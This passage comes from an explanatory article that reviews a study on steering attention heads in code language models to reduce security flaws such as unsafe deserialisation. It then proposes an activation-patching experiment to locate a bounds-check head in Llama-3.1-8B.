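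DuoSteer, the researchers' final method, adds a second push towards correct code. It compares safe programs that work with safe programs that don't, and applies the difference to heads chosen by a separate zeroing test. It eliminated the detected deserialisation flaws and raised correctness to 94.1%. It also helped with four of the five flaws when the researchers chose the settings on separate data. When the model sampled its tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, DuoSteer raised the combined score for all five flaws. The gain for deserialisation shrank from 73.3 points to 29.9, but results for the other four flaws were better than in the main test.

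These results show that changing the outputs of selected groups of heads can make generated code safer, but they are weaker evidence that it matters which heads are selected. Yan and Yao state that steering random heads didn't reduce vulnerabilities, but give no figures. They argue that a random set would almost never include the important heads. However, a random set of 64 heads would on average include four of the top 64, so figures would have been useful.

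The results also don't show what the heads respond to. GPT-4.1 labelled how the two programs in each same-prompt pair differed. The safe program's main change was an added check in 44% of the cross-site scripting pairs but only 10% of the deserialisation pairs. In 71% of the deserialisation pairs, the main change was replacing a dangerous function with a safer one. A head that favours safe code in those pairs may only be favouring a function name other than `pickle.loads`, which can run an attacker's code when it loads data. Across all five flaws, the main change was an added check in about 28% of the same-prompt pairs. Ranking the heads again on only the pairs with an added check would help in finding heads that respond to safeguards.

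Yan and Yao repeated the steering with 2,500 pairs from Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. When they steered the heads ranked by zeroing, detected cross-site scripting fell from 27.5% to zero and deserialisation flaws fell from 35.3% to 17.6%, but certificate validation flaws stayed at 19.6%. They didn't report steering probe-ranked heads in Qwen or compare the two rankings for that model, so the evidence that the rankings differ comes only from Llama.

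Yan and Yao acknowledge that they removed heads one at a time, which misses interactions between heads. They also suggest replacing a head's output with its output on another program instead of with zeros, which would leave out the effect of the head's average output.

None of the five flaws involves memory, which is the larger gap for bounds checks. Python checks list indices itself, so an index past the end of a list normally causes an error instead of reading the memory beyond it. The study also measured a preference for writing safe code, and the heads behind that preference may differ from those that matter when the model judges someone else's function.

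### An experiment to identify a bounds-check head

The `i < n` and `i <= n` functions from the worked example could provide the missing evidence. The model would first have to answer correctly for both functions and for the control programs described earlier. Older models often made mistakes on such code. *To Err is Machine* (2024) reports that 80 of 159 model responses explaining bounds checks or null-pointer checks were wrong.

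The next step is to write roughly 400 variants of the pair, with different names, types and surrounding code, and set half of them aside. On the other half, we patch each head's output from the faulty program into the safe one and keep the 20 heads for which this lowers $D$ the most. As before, $D$ is the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes" when the model is asked whether the function can read past the end of the array.

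The second half uses the five patches below to distinguish a bounds-check head from the alternatives. The receiving program is safe in every row, so $D$ starts positive. "Any check" means a head that responds whenever a check is present, even if the check is incorrect.

| Copy the head's output from | Into | Bounds-check head | Head that detects `=` | Head that detects any check | Head that tracks length |
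|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i <= n` | `i < n` | $D$ falls | $D$ falls | No change | No change |
| `if (i > n) return -1;` | `if (i >= n) return -1;` | $D$ falls | $D$ rises | No change | No change |
| `m < n`, then reads `a[i]` | `i < n` | $D$ falls | No change | No change | No change |
| A comment in place of the check | `i < n` | $D$ falls | No change | $D$ falls | No change |
| `i < n` plus a long comment | `i < n` | No change | No change | No change | $D$ changes |

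In the first four rows, the two programs need the same number of tokens. In the last row they have different lengths, so the patch copies the head's output only at the tokens of the question, which is the same in both prompts. Patching a head that always promotes "No" wouldn't change $D$ in any row, because its output would be the same for both programs. With 200 pairs and 20 heads, the five patches take 20,000 runs, about a tenth of what it takes to screen all 1,024 heads of a model like Llama-3.1-8B.

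A head that passes all five tests carries information about whether the check is correct, although earlier components may have computed it. Mean ablation can then test whether the model's prediction depends on the head. If the mean is taken over equal numbers of safe and faulty programs, $D$ should fall on the safe programs and rise on the faulty ones, because the head no longer distinguishes them. General damage would more likely move $D$ in the same direction on both. The effect should also be larger than that of ablating random heads from the same layer. If $D$ doesn't change, other heads may be compensating, so it's worth ablating the shortlisted heads together.

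The last step is to test the head on real code, using fixes like the one in the SerenityOS parser. Each fix gives three programs: the vulnerable version, the same version padded with a comment as long as the fix, and the fixed version. A bounds-check head should contribute about the same amount to $D$ on the first two and more on the third. A head that tracks length should contribute about the same amount on the second and third. The test should include several kinds of comment, because the choice made a big difference in Bian and colleagues' experiments. At equal length, CodeBERT ranked the two versions correctly in 83% of pairs when the padding consisted of real comments, but in only 28% when it consisted of hyphens.
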